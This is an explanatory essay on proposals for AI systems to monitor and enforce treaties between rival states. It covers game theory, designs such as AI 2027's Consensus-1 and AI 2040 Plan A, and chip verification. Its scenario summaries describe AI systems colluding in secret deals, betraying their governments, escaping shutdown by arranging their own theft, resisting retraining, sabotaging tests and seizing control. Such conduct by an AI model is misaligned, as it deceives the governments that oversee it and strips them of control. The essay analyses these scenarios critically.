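# AI systems as neutral enforcers of international agreements

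## What would an AI treaty enforcer do, and why would states want one?

An AI treaty enforcer is a proposed AI system that rival states would put in charge of an agreement between them. Depending on the proposal, it would monitor the signatories, decide whether any of them had cheated, punish those that had, or do all three. The agreement might cap missiles, ban a class of autonomous weapon, or limit AI development. Nobody has built such a system, and no treaty provides for one.

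The proposals respond to an old difficulty in enforcing agreements between states. Within a country, a court can order payment for a broken contract, and officers can collect it if the loser refuses. States have no common government above them to do this, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy, though they don't mean disorder by it. Many treaties hold anyway, but they are harder to sustain when a state could gain a great deal by cheating, as is often the case with limits on weapons.

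### Watching, judging and punishing

Holding a state to a treaty involves three jobs. Monitoring means collecting evidence about what the parties (the states bound by the treaty) are doing. Adjudication means deciding whether that evidence shows a breach. Enforcement means penalizing the party in breach or physically stopping it. The common term "verification" covers the first two jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines it as the processes and tools that give one party more confidence that the other is following the rules.

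Monitoring is the best developed of the three. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out the promises and a separate body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), checks them. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has an inspectorate. Where a treaty has no inspectors, states watch each other with their own satellites and spies. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, notes that they did this under the Cold War agreements on strategic missiles.

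Adjudication is more limited. The International Court of Justice can judge only states that have accepted its jurisdiction. IAEA inspectors report to a board of member governments, which votes on whether the findings amount to non-compliance. Under many other agreements, each party decides for itself whether there has been a breach.

Enforcement is even weaker. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force if none of its five permanent members vetoes the move. Otherwise the parties must enforce the agreement themselves. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement by force. More often, the parties retaliate in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to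 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

Retaliation is a crude way to enforce restraint because it can punish an accident as if it were deliberate. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both refrained from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, Hitler answered with the Blitz, and the restraint ended. Neither side had a trusted judge to ask whether the first raid was an accident, though having one might not have prevented the escalation.

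### Why a good bargain can still collapse

A treaty may need an enforcer even if it benefits everyone who signs it. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so there is normally some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational leaders can still fail to reach it for two reasons. The first is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and good reasons to bluff about it. The second, called the commitment problem, is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain, even if neither is bluffing.

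Fearon illustrates this problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may never get peace, because neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who has been shot in the back is dead and cannot respond as a cheated customer can, by shopping elsewhere next time.

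For example, suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. State A wins 70% of the time if it attacks first and 40% if B does. A will attack unless peace gives it more than 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. B wins 60% of the time if it attacks first, so it will attack unless peace gives it more than 0.5. Together they need more than 1.1, but there is only 1 to share, so no division keeps the peace, even though they would avoid losing a total of 0.2 by not fighting. Fearon doubts that real cases are often this extreme. He thinks a first-strike advantage usually just narrows the range of workable deals.

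He gives more weight to shifts in power over time. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would demand in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nothing would have held it to the promise once it had grown stronger. In this account each side understands the other's motives. Better monitoring alone would not have solved the problem, because inspections in 1914 could not have constrained what Russia did in 1920.

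*freeing thucydides*, a speculative essay on the online forum LessWrong, bases its case for an AI enforcer on this point. The American states once handed control of armed force to a federal government that could bind them all, but rival powers have never had a global institution they could trust in that way. The essay proposes that a powerful AI system might become one, and credits the core idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. An enforcer would be valuable even if no war were likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that states waste resources on arms races because they cannot make enforceable promises.

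### When cheating pays

An enforcer deters a breach when cheating costs more, on average, than it brings in. Let G be the gain from a breach, L the penalty, and p the chance that others both catch the cheat and punish it. A state that weighs these coolly will comply when

p × L > G.

If a secret weapons programme is worth 10 to a state and the penalty would be a loss of 50, the probability p of incurring the penalty must exceed 10/50, or 0.2, to deter the state.

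That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because p is the product of several probabilities. Suppose inspectors notice nine breaches in ten, a court confirms nine in ten of those, and other governments act on one confirmed finding in five. Then p is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162, and the expected penalty is 8.1, which is less than the gain from cheating. Flawless inspectors and a flawless court would raise p only to 0.2, where a state would be indifferent between complying and cheating. In this invented example, p is low mainly because governments rarely act on confirmed breaches. Today, enforcement depends on governments that have other business with the offender. Anyone who thinks real treaties resemble this example has a reason to want an AI system that enforces treaties as well as monitoring them.

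The condition also assumes that the cheating state can still be punished after the breach. If the breach has made the state strong enough to withstand sanctions and defeat an attack, L is zero and no value of p is high enough to deter it. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this problem in a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The threat of future punishment can keep people honest when they deal with each other repeatedly, but in this model the game ends when AGI arrives. Threatening to race in the next round if the other country races in this one works well while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and caution is more beneficial than racing in the meantime, but it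 works less well as AGI gets closer.

The key factor in such cases is breakout time, the time a party needs to gain a decisive advantage after it stops complying. If breakout takes six months, detection takes three and adjudication takes four, the penalty comes a month too late, however large it is.

Whether AI would ever confer that sort of advantage is uncertain. According to Katzke and Futerman (2024) in *The Manhattan Trap*, it would require both a leap in military capability too fast for rivals to match and the means to defeat their nuclear deterrents. If progress is more gradual, rivals can keep pace, penalties remain effective, and the simple condition is a fair guide.

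### What a machine might add

Speed is the most obvious attraction, because a state may be able to break out of a treaty's limits quickly. An AI system could compare incoming data with those limits around the clock and reach a finding in minutes. This helps only if analysis is the slow step. If the delay comes from getting inspectors into a site, or from governments arguing over what to do, faster analysis changes little unless the parties also agree to let the system's findings take effect without their further approval.

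A machine could also check far more than human inspectors can, reading every shipping record and power meter where people can only sample. But the parties would have to hand over those records, and states resist monitoring that might expose their weaknesses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the ideal as a trusted third party that inspects everything, reports only whether the rules were kept, and perhaps enforces them too. It proposes mechanisms on AI chips for this role. The parties would then be relying on the machine to keep their information confidential as well as to inspect it accurately.

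The boldest claim, made in *freeing thucydides*, is that an AI system in control of weapons could plausibly come with strong guarantees that it will follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. Current methods do not provide such guarantees. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that uses people's ratings to train a system, sometimes fails to produce the behaviour developers intended. The LessWrong essay itself concedes that inspecting a system's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, does not reveal how it will act, and that someone could subtly sabotage a jointly trained successor. It responds that verification need only be good enough for agreement, not perfect. This is persuasive for a system that files reports, which people can check, but much less so for one that controls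 weapons.

Finally, a government can pressure a human inspector through their home country, pension or next posting, and an AI system has none of these. But some company or government will have trained the system and will own the building it runs in, so it is neutral only if training has not given it its makers' interests. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes instead that each state's own AI agents refuse instructions that breach a designated treaty, so that no machine is placed above the parties.

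### Would frightened states need an enforcer?

Katzke and Futerman think a treaty against superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would hardly need enforcing. They start from the racers' premise that whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, trying to build it invites a pre-emptive attack, losing control of it would be ruinous, and even succeeding would let a few people in the winning country override democratic government. A state that understood these risks would prefer that nobody raced.

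They call the situation a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would do best by racing alone. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above one in nine. Rough verification would do, and the prospect of the conflict that a breach would set off "may be enforcement enough".

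Fearon would partly agree. He thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate in a game with this structure if coordination were their only problem. But this also implies that if states that can talk to each other keep racing, they are probably playing a different game.

Abraham and colleagues work out when one game turns into the other. Suppose the first country to reach AGI gains 100 and the second gains 20, and a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating against a cautious rival then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24. Mutual caution is stable if the shared harm from hasty development exceeds 24, but both countries accelerate if the harm is smaller. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma and arrives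 at mutual sabotage. The dispute with analysts such as Root is therefore largely about the size of that harm.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds that once a race is under way, the prospect of a catastrophe that would harm every state equally doesn't affect the choice between deploying now and waiting, so states deploy however bad the catastrophe would be. This result assumes that waiting makes no one safer because the rival will deploy anyway, and a working treaty would remove that assumption. Tan proposes holding whoever deploys unsafely liable and forcing the winner to share the gains, both of which require someone to collect the money.

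The argument from fear is also limited to technologies that endanger their owners, whereas most weapons endanger the other side. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable.

Its greatest weakness, though, is that it assumes states are rational and well informed about what they are building. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a state that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it abstains. The state considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. By the same reasoning, it would abstain if a treaty reduced the chance of the rival building to below 10%, but whether a treaty could do that depends on how the rival sees the danger.

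*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) provides a model that can be used to test this. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and each state compares how bad a catastrophe would be with the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with modest uncertainty about who would win, the formulas imply that a state pauses alongside a pausing rival if it considers a catastrophe more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. If the rival is racing, that threshold rises to about 8.9. The model gives both states the same ratio and leaves differing beliefs to later work, but its formulas can be applied to a case where one state's ratio is 5 and the other's is 1. The less worried state races whatever its rival does, and that is enough to make the more worried state race too, even though it would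 have kept a pact with a state that shared its view.

By the same formulas, an expected penalty (p × L) of only about 7% of the prize would make the doubter prefer to pause alongside its rival. Even a state that saw no cost in catastrophe would need a penalty of only about 20%. Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that fear of catastrophe can replace much of the enforcement. But someone has to impose the rest of the penalty before the doubter wins, while they still can. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* agrees that no state that understood the threat would defect, but still calls for strict monitoring, backed if necessary by military force, because some leaders may think the same technology offers a 95% chance of wealth and power.

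## What designs have been proposed, and where do governments stand?

An early proposal for using AI to enforce limits on AI gave the job to whoever was leading the race to build it. In an extended abstract from 2011, Shulman and Armstrong compared that race with the race to build the atomic bomb. They concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder. The gain would come from avoiding a contest over an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems at an ever faster pace. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs between 1945 and 1964, and the latecomers still ended up with a working deterrent, but a state only months behind in an intelligence explosion might be many generations of weapons behind. Control would be harder because bomb-making requires rare materials and large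 plants that inspectors can look for, while AI research, as they saw it, needed only skilled people and computers.

They briefly suggest a way out. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers might use the systems to impose safety rules on everyone and take the remaining steps slowly. In Fearon's analogy of two gunslingers, one would win and then become the sheriff. That might suit the winner, but it gives the other side no reason to hold back and makes winning the race more attractive.

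Shulman later returned to the subject with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), this time with an enforcer shared by both sides. The paper is mainly about whether AGI would let an institution pursue fixed goals for millions of years, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. In discussing why anyone would build such an institution, it suggests that states with conflicting values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then arm those systems to uphold it. The paper calls this possible solution to commitment problems speculative.

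A jointly built enforcer is only useful if it keeps to its mandate, and the paper describes in some detail how it might. Error-correcting codes and redundant copies would protect the stored mandate from corruption. A bigger worry is that the system's goals would drift as it learned about the world. For important decisions, the institution could start fresh copies that had not had a chance to drift, brief them in different ways and have them debate the decision. It could also take majority votes among systems with different histories, which would cancel out random drift.

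These precautions preserve whatever goals the system started with, including any mistakes in them. Giving the system the right goals at the start is the alignment problem, which the authors describe as unsolved, though they suspect that enough time and effort would solve it. They argue only that such institutions are feasible, and they think that getting rival powers to agree is a much larger obstacle than the cost.

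### Consensus-1

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed picture of a jointly built enforcer in *AI 2027*, a story about a race between two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. They wrote it as a forecast with two endings and recommend neither.

In the "race" ending, the United States and China have superintelligent AI systems by 2029 and have used them to fill their arsenals with drone swarms and new missiles. The two AI systems then propose that both countries stop the buildup and replace their AI systems with a single successor, Consensus-1, programmed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The old systems design the new one together, along with the hardware it runs on. America replaces all the chips that ran its old system, under international monitoring.

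The authors also suggest that the mechanism might be possible outside the story. AI companies already write a "Spec", a document of goals and rules, and train their models to follow it. The authors argue that someone who could make a superintelligence follow a Spec "can align it to a Treaty" too. They concede that nobody can do this today, but expect it to be easy once researchers have solved alignment for superintelligence.

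That seems right, since a treaty is another document. But the builders of an enforcer also have to convince a suspicious rival that the training worked, whereas a company training a model has to convince only itself. Even the company's task is beyond current methods. *AI 2027* describes developers who can observe that a model seems to be following its Spec so far, but can't check whether the training succeeded.

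The "slowdown" ending illustrates the harder task. American diplomats tell China that its AI is probably misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and offer to prove it if they can examine the system's weights. Chinese leaders suspect a ruse and refuse, but they agree to run American-designed tests on their own machines. The system passes. The Americans reply that it may have sabotaged the tests, and the talks get no further. Solving alignment would not by itself end such a dispute, because each government would still need evidence it could accept from the other.

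### Would a defector have to fight itself?

Even if both states trusted the new system, neither would want to disarm first during the changeover. *AI 2027* proposes replacing the old systems gradually on both sides, so that cheating becomes more dangerous as the work proceeds. A state that defected when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran the treaty-bound AI, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. Secret data centres would be a poor way around this, because once most of a country's infrastructure ran the treaty-bound AI, that AI would search for them.

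This protection grows with the share of infrastructure replaced. Assume that force is proportional to computing infrastructure and that two states have one unit each. At 30% replacement, a defector has 0.7 units against 1.3, which gives it poor odds. At 5%, it has 0.95 against 1.05, which is close to the even fight it would have faced with no treaty. There is therefore hardly any protection at the start, when the parties trust each other least.

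It also arrives later if the states are unequal. Let the stronger state have s times its rival's infrastructure, and let r be the share of its own that it has replaced. It still outguns everything arrayed against it while

s × (1 − r) > s × r + 1, or r < ½ × (1 − 1/s).

A state twice as strong as its rival could defect and still have the advantage until it had replaced 25% of its systems. For a state five times as strong, which is OpenBrain's lead in computing power at one point in the slowdown ending, the threshold is 40%. No lead lasts past the halfway mark, because most of the state's own infrastructure would then be fighting for the treaty. The argument therefore works well for the second half of the process, but during the first half a much weaker state has little more protection than it had before it signed.

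The assumption that force is proportional to infrastructure also makes the treaty look more secure than it would be. A government planning to defect could first replace the computers that run its hospitals and tax offices, and leave the ones that control missiles until last. It could then be 60% compliant by chip count and still have nearly all its military power. The parties could fix this by scheduling the replacement according to what each system controls, but they would have to disclose that information to each other.

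The defector also chooses when to break the treaty. It knows where the treaty-bound machines are, and its power stations supply their electricity, so it can plan to cut them off in the first minutes. The 30% would resist only if it had its own power and defences and recognised the breach before its electricity was cut.

The argument depends most on the replacement system being bound by the treaty. If it has other loyalties, every chip that a state converts makes matters worse. This happens in the race ending. Both original AI systems are misaligned, and they make the deal as a compromise to avoid fighting each other. Consensus-1 inherits their goals, faces no rival, and kills nearly everyone in 2030. Inspectors could confirm that every chip is running Consensus-1 without detecting that it is misaligned.

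### Treaties with secret terms

Consensus-1 also serves a hidden bargain in the slowdown ending, although there the American system, Safer-4, is loyal to its makers. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is disloyal and secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The two systems draw up a decoy treaty for the public and design Consensus-1 to enforce their real agreement. They instruct it to put enforcement ahead of any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, but Chinese leaders hear only about the decoy. Around 2030, an AI-assisted coup removes them from power.

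The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, reworks the idea with more attention to hardware in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In this story, a misaligned American system, Agent-4, avoids shutdown by letting Chinese hackers steal it. It allies with the Chinese system Deep-2, spreads to more than a dozen countries and gains control of weapons there. The two systems then threaten Elara-3, a loyal American system, and the three reach a settlement. Deep-2 will get half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Consensus-1 is to enforce this secret division along with a public arms control treaty on AI. The White House knows about the division and accepts it, but the governments relying on Deep-2 and Agent-4 do not know about it.

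To enforce anything, Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips. That requires new "treaty-compliant" chips, which can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. Until then, the parties rely on measures that inspectors can check by eye. They switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can use them to train new models. Intelligence agencies hope to keep undeclared computing below 5% of the world total. The first treaty-compliant chips arrive in the spring, and by the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips. A speed limit on AI development then replaces the ban.

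The interim stage looks less stable than it does in the story. If 5% of the world's chips were hidden and 10% were running legally, there would be half as many hidden chips as legal ones, and the hidden chips would still have their cables. The parties would be relying on human inspectors and spies to hold each other to the treaty when cheating would be most advantageous.

The secret terms are another reason for caution. At the end of the year, the three AI systems are fairly, but not entirely, confident that they have built their bargain into Consensus-1. The governments that signed the treaty have much less basis for predicting what it will do than these superhuman designers, who can't be sure themselves.

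The authors chose the plot, so the stories aren't evidence that AI systems would conspire in this way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, found the 2026 sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. The stories are most useful as a test of the design. They show how it could fail without any signatory noticing if systems that people can't fully inspect draft the enforcer together.

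### Why leaders might agree anyway

*freeing thucydides* argues that rivals would accept such an arrangement despite the risks. In its account, the long competition between states will end in one of two ways. Rapid growth driven by AGI might let one power outgrow the rest. If the outcome stays uncertain, all sides would do better to have AI systems negotiate a settlement and to give up their armed forces in return for a guaranteed share of whatever is at stake. Either way, control of force would end up with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

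The second outcome requires that AI systems be able to construct the deal and that people trust them enough to go along with it.

The essay argues that incompatible goals need not prevent agreement. Two sides that want the same indivisible prize could hold a lottery weighted by their strength, which each would prefer to a destructive war with similar odds. The argument fails if each side values the other's losses for their own sake, because then the destruction is no longer a loss to both, but the author finds that case contrived. AI systems would also have ways of reassuring each other that governments lack. They could train a successor together, inspect each other's weights, or place weights in joint custody.

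On trust, the essay points out that by the time such a deal was on offer, leaders would probably depend on AI systems to run much of their economies and armed forces, and the same systems would be explaining why the deal was good. This makes agreement more likely, but it is hardly reassuring, since the Chinese leadership comes to sign the decoy treaty in *AI 2027* in the same way. The author does see a related danger. If AI systems are loyal to political leaders personally, the leaders of the major powers could divide the world among themselves and make the arrangement permanent.

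The essay expects small agreements to come first and ratchet towards comprehensive ones, without requiring a single grand bargain. It suggests that a billion "saintly" AI systems of human ability might be enough, without superintelligence. The deal must be better than the alternative, which for a declining power might be pre-emptive war or being decisively outgunned within months.

A reader's comment under the essay identifies its weak point, which is that as the stakes rise, the fear of losing may become intolerable before anyone has built an enforcer. Then, the reader writes, "the situation ends in fire". The reader asks why AI should be expected to improve coordination faster than it increases the danger. The essay acknowledges that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but answers that it also increases the pressure to negotiate. That pressure doesn't supply the necessary chips,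 though, and if an enforcer takes most of a year to install, as in the 2026 scenario, a state that expects to be outgunned within months can't wait for it.

### Leaving enforcement to governments

The AI Futures Project turned from forecasting to recommending in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes a more conventional approach. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the delay would come from slower research, more transparency from AI laboratories, and a wider spread of power among companies and countries.

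In their notes to a podcast episode about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say its members would include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing, with no global regulator. They estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in data centres large enough for states to declare, which removes much of the difficulty that Shulman and Armstrong foresaw in 2011. The verification hardware might add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

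The inspections are backed by a threat. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" among the plan's methods for keeping AI progress reversible. The United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own by doing so. AI systems would take control only much later, once people were certain the systems were fully aligned.

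The members, together called the Consortium, still have to decide what to prohibit. In general, they prohibit what most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's view weighted by its bargaining power. In the plan's example, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want it banned because safety tests done before release would no longer mean much. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban that applies to both countries.

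*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on LessWrong, objects that this is only half an agreement. Treaties normally leave less to raw bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Plan A would let each country cripple the other's economy but has no procedure for settling a disagreement before one of them does. The critic doubts that the omission is accidental, since any procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

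A co-author of the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He argued that even without one, open research combined with the mutual threat would significantly improve on the present situation. The critic answered that without such a procedure, states would be less willing to sign. A country that depended less on computing might destroy everyone's to come out ahead. There is also no equivalent of the radar stations that detect a missile launch, so the evidence that AI development had become dangerous would come from experts who are notorious for disagreeing.

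The critic seems right about the obstacle to signing. The author compares Plan A with having no deal, but a government would also compare it with the risk of giving a rival a switch that turns off its economy. An AI enforcer could not supply the missing procedure in the 2031 example, because the presidents are arguing about what the rule should be, and an adjudicator can only apply a rule that the parties have already made. The enforcer would be more useful for the critic's other problem, judging whether the danger signal is real, provided that both sides accepted its judgement.

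Another doubt is whether China would want such a deal. The plan assumes that China would sign because it expected to fall behind. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and is unsure that it will grow or that Beijing would see it as a mortal threat. The author replied that whichever side is losing has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would want one more if China caught up. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

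The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants a much stricter and more centralized agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would cap the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that anyone may use to train an AI system, and would check compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners use them. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Existing AI applications would remain available.

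A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It requires each party to prevent dangerous development on its own territory and to help, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop it in countries that have not signed. Some AI activity could continue under international supervision, but only in states that had joined. Article IX would place auditors from an international agency inside high-risk organisations, including former AI research groups, and the auditors' findings would go to an Executive Council. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that the monitors would have trouble distinguishing benign from dangerous AI work.

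The MIRI design is therefore closer than Plan A to the nuclear inspectorate described earlier, and as with the inspectorate, officials may confirm a breach and then do nothing about it. An AI enforcer could in principle act without waiting for officials, but the agreement would rule out one like Consensus-1 because its purpose is to prevent anybody from building a superintelligence. Consensus-1 also can't be designed until two superintelligences exist, so it can't prevent the race to build them, although it can end an arms race between them.

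### Where governments stand

All of these designs depend on cooperation between Washington and Beijing, and the signs in 2026 were mixed. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, reported that Xi Jinping had expressed interest in a joint effort on AI governance, and urged Donald Trump to seek a treaty when Xi visited Washington in September. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* described the two countries moving apart, with the Trump administration taking a voluntary, security-focused approach to AI and China hoping to build an alternative set of institutions to govern it. The two countries would find it hard to establish a shared enforcer without a common forum.

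Weapons rules may constrain an AI enforcer that uses force. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Those talks would presumably cover an AI system that could order strikes on a treaty violator.

No state appears to have proposed an AI enforcer. Much of the debate in Geneva is about how to keep people in control of weapons, and an armed AI enforcer would reduce that control.

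## What could an AI enforcer observe without exposing a state's secrets?

All of these designs need evidence, and most of it is inside the states that the enforcer is supposed to police. How much a state will share depends on what else the evidence would reveal.

### Evidence for a limit on weapons

Countries rely heavily on satellites to check a cap on missiles. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so rivals can count them without anyone's permission. But satellite images don't show what is inside a missile, which can determine whether it is legal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, because the two missiles carried different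 warheads. American inspectors also spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, where they could X-ray any container big enough to hold a banned missile.

For a ban on nuclear tests, the first evidence comes from seismometers, which can detect an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away. Other sensors sample the air for radioactive gases that leak from the test site. If the readings are ambiguous, someone has to inspect the site.

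Autonomous weapons are much harder to check. A legal drone and an illegal one might differ only in their software, which the owner can change after the inspectors leave. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 survey from Oxford, detailed rules for mobile AI-enabled weapons face severe political obstacles. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts from either side can repeat, but that nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will behave dangerously.

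Machine learning already helps people sort through the older kinds of evidence. The IAEA's cameras record more footage of nuclear sites than inspectors can easily review, and the agency has been developing software to pick out the relevant frames. Marcum and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to find Chinese surface-to-air missile sites in satellite images. Using its shortlist, four novices searched nearly 90,000 square kilometres in an average of 42 minutes, which was about as accurate as an unaided search and about 80 times faster. For the nuclear test-ban network, Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013) built a statistical program called NET-VISA that missed about 60% fewer seismic events than the automatic system then in use.

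These are real gains, but all three programs work on evidence that the monitors already have. They don't get an inspector through a gate.

### Evidence for a limit on AI development

Suppose a treaty requires states to declare any AI training run that uses more than a certain number of arithmetic operations, and to let others monitor it. The enforcer would need to know where the chips are, how much work they have done and what that work was.

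Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips to the data centres that use them, count them there, and leave cameras to check that they stay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours this over searching for secret data centres. Future chips might also prove their location by answering signals from servers in known places, since a quick reply can't have come from far away. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could use it to answer from somewhere else.

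Sales records would help to find the chips already in use. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of them, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the plan described earlier. The remaining 1.5% might still matter, since it would be 150,000 chips if the world had 10 million AI chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count a few thousand chips running for several months as large-scale use. The missing chips would be fairly harmless if they were scattered among small owners, but not if one government had collected them.

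Large data centres are easy to spot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes sites that did not match what companies had announced, which is a good reason to check declarations against satellite images. Power meters show roughly how hard the chips are working. They reveal much less about the task, and a government could try to disguise a forbidden job as a permitted one.

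Inspectors can check for hidden computing by accounting for how a data centre's chips were used. A data centre with 10,000 chips, for example, can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares what the chips did, and inspectors rerun a random sample of the declared jobs to see whether they produce the declared results. If inspectors can account for 7.1 million chip-hours, at most 100,000 remain for anything hidden. If that is too few for an illegal training run, they can rule one out without having to search for it. However, rerunning the jobs requires a computer that the inspectors trust to report accurately and the operator trusts with its code and data.

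A cruder method, which requires no access to the code, is to limit communication between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve users but would be inefficient for large-scale training. This protection will weaken as developers find ways to train models with less communication.

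### Why proof can also be espionage

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have provided reassurance, because seismometers could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, but they would also have created opportunities to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

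*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) connects this episode to an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. A state has to see enough of its rival's forces to know that the rival is complying, but what it sees may also reveal where to strike. Sometimes the least access that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow, so they reach no deal, even if both would prefer a treaty that held.

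How often this happens depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are easy to recognise from a distance, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI data centre is as easy to recognise from outside as a silo, but the same chips inside may serve a commercial chatbot, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme. An inspector checking a limit on training might learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

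Better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. A system that can spot a forbidden training run in a laboratory's logs can probably also work out the laboratory's experiment schedule, and a rival that keeps the logs can analyse them again with next year's model. Daley describes the resulting spiral, in which the inspected state releases less, the other side becomes less certain that the state is complying, and domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

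This seems right for a monitor that belongs to the rival, but not for one that could not pass on what it had seen.

### An inspector that reports only a verdict

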